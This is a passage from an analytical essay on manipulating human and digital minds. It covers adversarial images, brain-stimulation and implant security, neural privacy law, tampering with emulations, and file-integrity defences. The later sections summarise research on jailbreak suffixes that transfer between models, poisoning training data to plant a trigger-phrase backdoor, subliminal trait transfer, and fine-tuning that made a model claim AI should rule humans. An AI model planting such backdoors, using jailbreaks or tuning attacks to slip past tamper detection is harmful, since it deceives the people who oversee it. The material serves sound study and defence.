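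Causation is harder to prove. If Trappey's estimate is right, 53 of every 100 people choose the mill after the flash and 47 without it. If the flash put nobody off, about 6 of the 53 signed because of it, so there is an 11% chance that the baker is one of them. No court could conclude from this that the flash caused her to sign. The regulator has a stronger argument if it addresses a group, which the wording of the ban allows, because it can then show that the flash changed some decisions without identifying whose. To do so, it must compare people who saw the flash with similar people who did not. The company may already have this comparison if its software learned to use the flash by testing it. Without access to the test logs, the regulator would have to run its own experiment, with thousands of participants if the effect is small.

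It would also have to prove significant harm. A slightly more expensive bag of flour would hardly count, but a contract that could ruin the bakery might. The Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time, which matters for an app that people use every day. It also makes clear that the company need not have intended the harm.

The wording on subliminal techniques therefore covers the kind of influence with the weakest evidence behind it. Most visible cues would have to fall under the other part of the ban, on purposefully manipulative techniques. The preamble supports including them, because it covers techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. The word "purposefully" makes this part of the ban difficult to apply. If an optimiser settled on a background picture because sales went up, there may be no record of anyone at the company deciding to manipulate customers,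 and the regulator would have to argue that leaving the choice to the software counts as purpose.

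## Stimuli optimised for the senses and devices in the brain

Hidden words and other unnoticed cues have weak effects at best, but psychologists mostly devised them by hand. A computer can instead use a model of vision to calculate how to change each pixel of a picture to produce a chosen effect. Researchers developed this technique to study how vision software fails, and several groups have since tried it on people.

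### How an adversarial image works

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a computer vision model misclassifies it. The model takes the brightness values of the pixels and outputs a probability for each label, such as "cat" or "dog". An attacker who has the model can calculate how each value affects each probability. To get a cat classified as a dog, the attacker slightly raises or lowers each value, whichever increases the probability of "dog", then recalculates and repeats. A limit, usually written ε, keeps each value from changing by more than a few of the 256 possible brightness levels.

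Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect on a model because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. A very simple model might multiply each value by a weight and add up the results, with weights that are all the same size but half of them negative. If every value shifts by two levels in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel out. If an attacker chooses the directions, none of them cancel, and the total is typically about 443 times as large (the square root of 196,608). Real models are more complicated, but they have the same weakness.

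Nobody can do this calculation for a human brain, so attackers can only compute the picture against software and hope that it affects people too. There was some reason to expect that it would, because a picture that fools one model often fools others with quite different designs.

### Tests on people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave each of ten vision models an extra layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does, then computed changes to pictures that fooled all ten at once. They allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels, enough for people to notice. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

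Any added pattern makes a briefly seen picture harder to interpret, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same patterns upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but stopped the pattern lining up with the picture. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. In another condition, neither of the available labels was correct. For example, people might have to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered the picture towards "dog". They chose the targeted label more than half the time, which is better evidence of steering because the pattern couldn't work just by hiding the right answer. When people could look for as long as they liked, the changes generally didn't alter what they saw.

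Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. They showed people two versions of the same picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Across three experiments, nearly 1,200 people chose the version that the models favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With a change of only two levels, people in one experiment chose that version 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a vision model that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures.

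The controls rule out several simpler explanations. In one experiment, the comparison picture carried the same pattern flipped left to right. In another, the researchers altered one version of a picture towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then sometimes asked which was more like a cat and sometimes which was more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

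Because the two versions show the same scene, even a very faint influence can tip the choice between them. Few decisions outside a laboratory are so evenly balanced. People made relatively few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered pictures, even with changes of 16 levels. The researchers suggest that a weak effect could still matter across a large population, and that a politician's photograph might be altered to look more trustworthy. They didn't test that, and making a picture look slightly more like a cat is very different from making a person look honest.

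In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could guess the labels that vision software had given to pictures that fooled it, including abstract patterns labelled as a bagel or a pinwheel. In the first of their eight experiments, 200 people chose between two labels and picked the machine's 74% of the time. But Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and alternative labels, agreement fell to nearly chance. Even when people guess the machine's label correctly, the picture hasn't necessarily fooled them.

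### Better models of human vision produce larger effects

Engineers can make a vision model harder to fool by training it on adversarial images. The changes that fool such a "robust" model often look meaningful to people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust models to alter pictures of animals, showed each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked people to choose among nine categories. With the largest changes in the range they studied, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size computed using an ordinary model had no targeted effect. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

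These changes were larger than those in Veerabadran's experiments. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to a picture, rather than the change to each value. Spread evenly, the allowed change would be about 20 brightness levels per value, but the software could concentrate it wherever it had the most effect. If most people call the result a dog, the software has arguably drawn a dog with very little change to the picture, rather than deceived anyone. Photo editors could already turn one animal into another, but the software does it automatically and with smaller changes than anyone expected.

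Robust models are imperfect guides to human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that pairs of robust models classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels. Each model agreed with people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

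The design guarantees the 50% average across the four models, because the two models in each pair always give opposite answers and a person must agree with exactly one of them. The result is still informative because no model did noticeably better than the others, even though people mostly agreed among themselves. The test of 17 more robust models, which the researchers hadn't used to make the images, doesn't have this limitation. Those models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

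A program that searches for the most effective picture will also find pictures that exploit mistakes in its model, and these will work on the model but fail on people. Park and colleagues' simulated people similarly overstated the effects found in real experiments about fivefold. An attacker would therefore have to test the pictures on real people, which is easy for a large platform but hard for most others.

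### Pictures designed from brain responses

Some researchers optimise pictures against a model of brain activity instead of a model that assigns labels. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues worked with three macaques that had electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps recognise objects. On the first day, they recorded how sites in this area, typically ten, responded to ordinary pictures. Overnight, they fitted a vision model to these responses and used it to design barely visible changes to new pictures. The changes were meant to raise the activity of chosen sites without affecting the others.

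When the monkeys saw the altered pictures the next day, one neural site fired an average of 514 times a second, compared with 54 to 294 for the original pictures, while nearby sites changed little. The model overestimated the size of the effects, and early work suggested that lowering activity was harder than raising it. The model also predicted that no single pattern would work on every picture, so the changes have to suit whatever the animal is looking at. To use this on a person, an attacker would need to control the video feed or display, and the method as tested also requires electrodes in the target's brain. The researchers measured the activity of neurons, which doesn't show whether the monkeys wanted or believed anything different afterwards.

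Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, used pictures rather than implants to try to change activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. They built models from brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs, then generated pictures to raise or lower amygdala activity. Six new volunteers viewed the pictures in a scanner. The pictures meant to raise activity did so compared with neutral photographs, but the reduction from those meant to lower it was too small to distinguish from chance. The generated pictures did no better than ordinary photographs that the model had selected. Many of the activating pictures showed faces with strong expressions, which advertisers have long used.

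In Li, Xie and colleagues' *MindPilot* (2026), ten people wore a cap that recorded their brain waves while software adjusted pictures in response. When people had memorised a target picture, they rated the generated pictures as more and more similar to it. In a separate task, the software tried to make people feel happier, using their ratings rather than their brain waves, and their average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants knew the aims of the study, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

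These experiments show that software can bias forced choices about what a picture resembles, change what people report seeing at a glance, and raise activity in chosen parts of the brain. None of them gave anyone a new belief or goal, or got anyone to do something they would otherwise have refused.

### Flashing light and seizures

Photosensitive epilepsy is much older proof that a stimulus can disrupt a brain without persuading the person of anything. In the roughly one person in 4,000 who has it, flashing lights or some high-contrast patterns can make large groups of neurons fire together and cause a seizure. Most are sensitive to somewhere between 3 and 30 flashes a second. Being sceptical doesn't protect them, because the effect doesn't depend on what the picture means.

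In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television included a few seconds of rapidly alternating red and blue. Ambulances took nearly 700 viewers, mostly children, to hospital. Many had never had a seizure before, so they had no reason to avoid the programme. Few people are susceptible to such a sequence, but it can still harm many, because one person in 4,000 is 2,500 people in an audience of ten million.

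Broadcasters reduce the danger by limiting the signal. Under the British regulator Ofcom's guidance, which resembles the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation, a sequence fails if it flashes more than three times a second over more than a quarter of the screen. The guidance defines a flash by how much the brightness rises and falls, and separately restricts changes to and from saturated red. Software can check a programme against these limits before it airs, without anyone judging what the programme means or what its makers intended. The limits don't protect every viewer, but they remove the most dangerous material.

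This defence works because researchers know roughly which signals cause harm, and because a few broadcasters control what goes out. Online, anyone can send a flashing picture. In 2016, someone sent one to the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who had written publicly about his epilepsy, and he had a seizure. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to send flashing images intending to harm someone with epilepsy. Phones and browsers can stop animations from playing automatically, which protects people even from senders the law can't reach.

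No comparable limit exists for adversarial images, because nobody has found a measurable property that separates harmful ones from ordinary pictures. Seizures can injure or kill, but they don't let the attacker choose what the victim thinks afterwards.

### What brain devices can read and change

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, in which an implant sends electrical pulses through electrodes deep in the brain. It mainly relieves tremor and stiffness, but the current can also affect mood. In 1999, Bejjani and colleagues described a patient who became profoundly sad within seconds of stimulation through one of her electrodes and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling lifted within about 90 seconds after they stopped the current. The change in mood evidently brought despairing thoughts with it. No present device can write a chosen belief into a brain, but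 one that alters mood can indirectly change what a person thinks.

Stimulating the brain can also alter perception. Salzman and colleagues showed in 1990 that stimulating small groups of neurons in monkeys biased the animals' judgements of which way dots were moving. Researchers have begun to use computer models to choose the stimulation, as they have with pictures. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) is one example.

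Reading the brain has advanced faster than writing to it. In 2023, Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner and a language model to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. This took many hours of scanning per person, and people could defeat it by thinking about something else. Implanted electrodes can do more. In 2025, Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. To keep the device from picking up private thoughts, they set it to start decoding only when the user imagined a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

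Cheap headsets that sit on the scalp reveal far less, but Martinovic and colleagues showed in 2012 that a consumer headset could still help an attacker guess private details such as a person's bank or where they lived. They flashed possible answers on a screen and looked for the brain's response to familiar ones, which reduced uncertainty by about 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. An attacker would need to control both the headset's data and what the wearer was looking at, as the maker of a game for the headset would.

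### Securing implants

An implant needs a radio link so that doctors can adjust it without surgery, but an attacker could exploit that link. In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (2018), Marin and colleagues found that a widely used commercial brain stimulator did not encrypt or authenticate its radio messages, so anyone in range with the right equipment could have read them, and the implant could not check who was sending it commands.

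Pycroft and colleagues, who called such attacks "brainjacking" in 2016, distinguished those that require no knowledge of the patient from those that do. An attacker of the first kind could cause serious harm by switching off the stimulation or draining the battery. To alter a patient's emotions or impulse control, the attacker would need to know where her electrodes are and how she responds to different settings, which suggests that medical records need as much protection as the radio link. The researchers reasoned that these attacks were possible, but no one had carried them out.

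Encryption alone isn't enough, because a legitimate user can make a mistake or have their equipment stolen. An implant should accept commands only from devices it can verify and keep its current within safe limits whatever command it receives. It should record every change, and the patient should be able to return it to known safe settings. The manufacturer has to keep fixing security flaws for as long as people carry the device, which may be decades. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new medical devices that can connect to the internet to plan for finding and fixing such flaws, but the law doesn't repair the implants people already have.

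Strict access control can itself be dangerous. If a patient collapses while travelling, an emergency doctor may need to turn off an implant without its password. Marin and colleagues proposed that the implant generate a temporary key from the patient's body signals and pass it to a programming device through direct contact with the patient. This would give a doctor at the bedside access while keeping out remote attackers, but it would not stop an attacker who can touch the patient.

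### Laws on mental privacy

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require informed consent. It also advises against non-medical uses for children and warns against monitoring employees' brains at work. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on what each country enacts.

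In 2021, Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed protections for it in 2025.

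Most of these rules concern data, so they limit what others may learn from a brain more than what they may do to it. Most harmful stimulation is left to ordinary criminal law and medical device rules. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering influence, since its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make subliminal techniques easier to use.

The laws' definitions also leave gaps. Colorado's law covers biological data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone, so a company that uses brain signals only to guess a customer's mood may fall outside it. California's law covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from other information. A headset reading that shows the baker is anxious therefore counts as neural data, but not if her assistant infers the same thing from her voice.

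## Tampering with the code and values of digital minds

A digital mind would consist of a file and a program that runs it, without the physical protection a skull gives a brain. Anyone with the file could do things to that mind that nobody can do to a person today.

### What an attacker can do with a copy

Suppose the baker is an emulation and the mill's agent has stolen a copy of her. He can read and edit the file, restore it to an earlier state after a conversation goes badly, and control everything the copy sees and hears. The copy might think it is at home talking to its sister, with no way to find out that it is a copy.

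Some of these powers require much more knowledge than others. To write a chosen belief into the file, the agent would have to know how a brain stores beliefs. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an economy in which emulations do most of the work, but engineers understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of useful changes to them. Rehearsing arguments on a copy takes computing time but no theory of the brain. It would even work on an encrypted copy that the agent could run but not read.

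Trial and error could also make up for some gaps in an editor's understanding of a digital mind. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests testing whether changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences make emulations more productive. He expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but the experimenter could delete those copies and keep the few successes. Someone could use the same method to look for changes that make a customer more trusting.

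### Rehearsing on a copy

Suppose the agent has 500 pitches, only one of which would get the baker to sign, and he doesn't know which. If she will listen only once, his chance is 0.2%. With an exact copy of her, he can try all 500 and then give the baker the one that worked. He would restore the copy each time so that every pitch is the first it hears. At ten minutes a pitch, the test would take about 83 hours. Hanson discusses emulations that run at 1,000 times human speed, and at that speed the test would take five minutes.

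A less accurate copy would help the agent less. Suppose the copy also accepts 1% of the pitches that the real baker would refuse. About five bad pitches will then succeed alongside the good one. If the agent picks one of the successes at random, the pitch will work on her roughly one time in five, which is still far better than one in 500. Today's imitations of living people may be much worse than this, since Park and colleagues' simulations greatly overstated people's reactions. An exact copy of an emulation would start with no such errors, but the original would keep changing after the theft.

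The example also assumes that the successful pitch would persuade the baker whenever she heard it. If every pitch instead had a 0.2% chance of catching her at a weak moment, the agent would learn little about a pitch from its success on the copy. He would have to find out what made the moment weak, perhaps a bad night's sleep, and wait for the original to have a similar moment. If he also controlled the original's surroundings, he could try to recreate those conditions.

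Rehearsing an attack already works against AI models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find text that made those models comply with requests they normally refuse. The same text often worked on commercial models whose files they had never seen, such as GPT-3.5, though it rarely worked on Claude 2. So an attacker may not need a copy of the target if a similar model is available.

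Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that an attacker could perfect an attack on one copy of a digital mind and then use it on every other copy. A con artist today, by contrast, has to adapt his approach to each new victim. In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to the copies of about 1,000 people, so a weakness in one of those people could affect a large part of the workforce.

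### Theft, loyalty and the ethics of emulation

The danger would depend largely on computer security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal. They tentatively favour publishing the technology, which they think would make it safer if the computers running emulations could be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they could not. They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Computers have become faster in the twelve years since, so some of that advantage is already gone.

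Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind-theft, because a thief could torture or enslave them, expose their secrets or take what others had invested in their skills. But he doubts that slavery would be common, because he expects competition to push wages down to a few times the cost of running an emulation, or less. An owner who still had to pay for the computer would then save little by not paying the worker. Like Eckersley and Sandberg's argument, this assumes that the thief pays for computing, since a thief who also stole the computing time would get the work for nothing. It also doesn't apply to a thief who wants secrets, or wants to use a stolen copy to deceive the victim's friends.

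The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's reasoning was not rigorous, even granting that emulations were possible. He asked why owners wouldn't use pain to make emulations work, as Stalin's and Hitler's labour camps did. Hanson replied, also on Econlib (2016), that he had not ruled out slavery but saw no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves, and that tortured slaves have never been known for their productivity. Both arguments rely on human history, in which no owner could edit what a slave wanted. An owner who could edit an emulation's desires might not need pain or wages to make it work.

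In much of this literature, employers and governments, rather than thieves, alter digital minds. Shulman describes how an organisation could produce workers it trusts by putting copies of one emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and by inspecting their software for signs of disloyalty. Since experience might change the workers' values, each would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. He thinks such workers could staff police forces and inspect compliance with treaties, but that the same method could support a permanent totalitarian state. The method resembles the mill agent's in its use of staged situations, resets and a search for the version that behaves as desired.

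Shulman also describes how competition might lead minds to change themselves without any attacker. If emulations earned barely enough to pay for their computers, a group that became slightly more productive could outbid the others. Everyone would then be under pressure to make changes that raised output, even ones that risked insanity or a change of values.

In Hanson's scenario, emulations agree to be put sometimes into simulations they can't distinguish from reality. When something unusual happens, they suspect a test, which makes them especially loyal. An employee might refuse a bribe, for example, because it could be a test. But an attacker could exploit this suspicion by convincing an emulation that a real crime was only an exercise.

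According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Anders Sandberg, the neuroscientist who wrote the paper on danger with Eckersley, warned in a talk that emulations might have no privacy and that others could copy, edit or instantly erase them. He suggested assuming, to be safe, that an emulation can have the same mental processes as the brain it imitates. The article's writer proposed rights for emulations, including the right not to have one's code manipulated and the right to full access to it. These two rights can conflict, because a mind that can open its own code can be talked into changing it or giving it away. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that the vulnerability of emulations is more a problem of designing institutions than of individual ethics. That seems right for security at least, since a kind owner can't protect an emulation if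 strangers can break into the computer.

Some claims in these works are much better supported than others. Any file can be copied, restored and given false inputs, so a mind stored as a file could be too. The claim that someone could write a chosen belief into an emulation depends on neuroscience that doesn't exist. Predictions about how often people would do such things are weaker still, because they also depend on assumptions about markets and laws. Hanson, for example, usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Bostrom and Shulman call their propositions very tentative.

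### Experiments on present AI models

Today's AI models are also files, so researchers can test some of these ideas on them, whether or not any model is a mind. The experiments show how a change spreads through a model and whether the model can detect it.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and examined why it works. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything besides numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 examples. Then they trained a "student" model on these examples and asked it 50 questions about animals, 100 times each.

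They mostly trained the students with a common shortcut called LoRA. Instead of adjusting all the numbers in a model, LoRA leaves each original table of numbers W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A.

B and A are narrow matrices learned in training, and α scales the correction. The rank, r, limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed on best at intermediate ranks, though the best rank varied by animal, and that it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

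The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before each conversation. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves; before training, the rate was 8.9%. The student was a version of Alibaba's Qwen model, and the prompts identified it as either Qwen or ChatGPT.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
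|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

In similar tests with cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the researchers applied the correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt. When they applied it everywhere except on that word, the effect nearly vanished.

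Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. An attacker who couldn't choose the training method and the prompt could not rely on it. But a trait that appears only with a particular prompt is easy to miss. Someone who tested the ChatGPT-trained student with the Qwen prompt would find that it favoured wolves less than an untrained model does, and nothing in the lists of numbers would look suspicious. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains them for customers, so the explanation may not cover those models.

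Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior much more widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model almost never did. A model trained on the same code didn't change in this way when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. An attacker who tried to alter one habit might therefore change others too, which could give the attack away.

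An attacker may also be able to plant a behaviour using very little training data. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. With 100 such documents the attack was unreliable, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. This behaviour was simple, though, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could give a model a new goal.

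Anthropic's tests of whether a model can detect tampering bear most directly on digital minds. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey recorded the activity pattern that a concept, such as a particular object, produced inside a model. He then added this pattern to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an inserted thought. The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, reported the insertion and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Lindsey's prompt told the models that a thought might be inserted, so the detection rate could well be lower without a warning. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, which may do better.

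In another of Lindsey's tests, he put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also inserted the matching concept into its earlier processing, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. The baker might likewise give reasons for her implanted trust in the mill.

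A 20% chance of noticing each insertion might protect a mind against repeated interference. If the chances were independent, the mind would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten insertions. But an attacker with a copy of the mind could try different strengths and timings until the copy noticed nothing, then use those settings on the original.

### When learning becomes tampering

Ordinary learning also changes a digital mind's file. An emulation's new memories would make it differ from the previous day's saved copy, so comparing the two would show a change but not whether anyone had interfered. An AI model may have no untouched version to compare with, because training produced all of its values.

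Tampering could be defined as any change to a mind that bypasses its perception and reasoning. This definition covers direct editing but not a rehearsed pitch, which its target would hear as ordinary speech. It would also count changes that a mind wants as tampering. Bostrom and Shulman mention people who might use such changes to break an addiction or protect their ideals from temptation.

Consent isn't enough to distinguish tampering from legitimate change, because whoever can edit a mind can also make it agree. Someone who consents freely may still fail to foresee a drawback, and her new motives may then make her unwilling to reverse the change. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a mind could approve or veto a change after seeing its effects, though like any earlier self they might also veto an honest change of mind. The workers Shulman describes are safe from lasting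 changes to their values only because they always restart from the same saved state, so they also keep nothing they learn.

A better test, taken from the definition of mental autonomy, is whether a mind would endorse a change if it saw how the change happened. Being convinced by an argument is normally some evidence that the argument is good, but it is much weaker evidence if someone tried 500 arguments and chose the one that worked. If the baker found out that the agent had done this, she would have good reason to think again. She might still decide that the argument was sound, and be angry only about the stolen copy. If a teacher tried 500 explanations of fractions on a copy of a willing pupil to find the clearest, the pupil would probably be grateful.

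This test works only if the attacker has left the mind's judgement intact, and a newly created mind has no earlier judgement to consult. Bostrom and Shulman think that giving an AI particular motivations is not generally wrong, and that an AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. But a designer who chooses an AI's motivations can also make it approve, so its approval is weak evidence that the designer treated it fairly.

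## Keeping a digital mind intact

A mind stored as a file would be easy to edit, but computer engineers have spent decades protecting files, and most of their tools would work on it. These tools can detect changes to a file, show which program a remote computer is running, and replace a damaged file with a clean copy. Nobody has an emulated mind to test them on, so the evidence comes from AI models and ordinary data.

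### Fingerprints and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and for the functions in common use nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches the first. If the baker were an emulation, she could pause each night and have a friend take her file's fingerprint then and again in the morning. If the two matched, nobody had altered her file overnight. If they differed, the friend would know that the file had changed, but not how or who changed it.

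The check fails if an intruder can replace the recorded fingerprint along with the file. Digital signatures make that harder. The baker signs the fingerprint with a private key that only she holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Her computer could also refuse any update to her file that lacks her signature.

Developers have begun to do this for AI models. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) released software that can sign models of any format or size. The software is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which explains that one signature covers a list of fingerprints, one for each file in the bundle, including the model's weights and configuration. It matters that the signature covers everything, because a model can behave differently with the same weights. One of Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving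 models named wolves 98% of the time under one prompt and 1% of the time under another, and someone who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

A thief with the baker's private key could sign an altered version of her. Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes a partial remedy, a public log of signatures that people can add to but not erase. The thief's signature would appear in the log, but someone has to be watching to notice it, and the altered version may already be running by then. The baker could also require signatures from two of three keys, held by herself, her sister and her lawyer.

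Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that a successful check confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended. The check does not show whether their intentions were good.

### Proving which program is running

Checking a stored file doesn't reveal what the computer does after loading it. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the machine that can help with this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware encrypts this part's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. The hardware also computes a hash of the software that loads at launch and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This lets someone elsewhere check what is running, a process called remote attestation.

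*Attestable Audit* (2026) combines this with fingerprints. A server whose code anyone can read computes the hash of the model weights it has loaded, and the hardware includes that hash in its signed evidence. This would let the baker's sister confirm from another city that a machine had loaded the right file into the right program.

Checking software only at launch would miss any later change. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly checks language models running on people's own devices. At regular intervals, a protected timer triggers a check of a few of the model's layers for a hidden pattern that the owner planted. If each check examined 3 of 30 layers at random and always recognised an altered layer, one check would catch a change to a single layer 10% of the time, and 50 checks would catch it 99.5% of the time. An attacker who made a brief change and then reversed it could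 still escape detection.

This protection slows a model only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting traffic between the processors slows a language model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to the machine can forge the proof, and the chip makers Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their protections. Users therefore still have to trust whoever houses the hardware, who might pose a greater threat to a digital mind than anyone else.

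### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, so only the key holder can read it. An operator running the baker this way couldn't read her thoughts or find the part of her that governs trust in suppliers. A thief couldn't rehearse pitches on her either, because he couldn't read her answers.

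It's uncertain whether an encrypted mind could exist. jessicata's blog post *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* argues that if digital computers can be conscious, so can encrypted versions of them, and that conscious encrypted minds are therefore probably possible. This argument won't convince anyone who doubts that computers can be conscious.

Encrypting a mind hides it from its operator but doesn't stop the operator from changing it. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that the property that lets a computer calculate with encrypted data also lets it alter that data. Nearly all systems that compute this way assume the operator may snoop but will follow instructions. An operator who doesn't follow them could damage the mind without being able to read it, and might even work out the key by returning altered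 results and watching how the owner reacts.

*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) proposes adding protected hardware that signs a record of the calculation. The owner uses the record to check that the operator ran the right program on the right inputs, and refuses to decrypt the result if the check fails. This means the owner has to trust the hardware again.

Encrypted computation is also very slow. On the fastest graphics processor tested in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters took 85.3 seconds to read a prompt of 130 tokens, roughly a hundred words. With eight processors, it still took 21.6 seconds. Without encryption, this takes a small fraction of a second.

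### Backups and voting copies

Fingerprints and attestation can reveal a change but can't reverse it. To reverse one, the baker needs backups, preferably stored so that no single intruder can reach them all. Restoring a backup erases everything she has learned since she made it. She should also keep some old ones, because if nobody notices an alteration for a month, every backup made that month will contain it.

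Copies can also check one another when nobody has a fingerprint that everyone trusts. Suppose that in each period an attacker has a 1% chance of altering any given copy, independently of the others, and that he makes the same change each time. At the end of the period, the copies vote and the majority version replaces the rest. With three copies, the attacker wins if he alters two or all three:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

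With five copies he has to alter at least three, and his chance falls to about 0.001%.

These figures depend on the copies failing independently, but all of them may run the same software, and a single flaw in it could let the attacker into every copy at once. Suppose the risk to each copy is still about 1%, but a tenth of that risk comes from a shared flaw.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority, all risks independent | The same, with a tenth of the risk shared |
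|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

When copies share a flaw, adding more beyond the third barely helps, because an attacker can use that flaw to compromise them all at once. If all of the risk came from the shared flaw, any number of copies would be as vulnerable as one. Using hardware from different makers, different software, and administrators who don't answer to the same person would help more.

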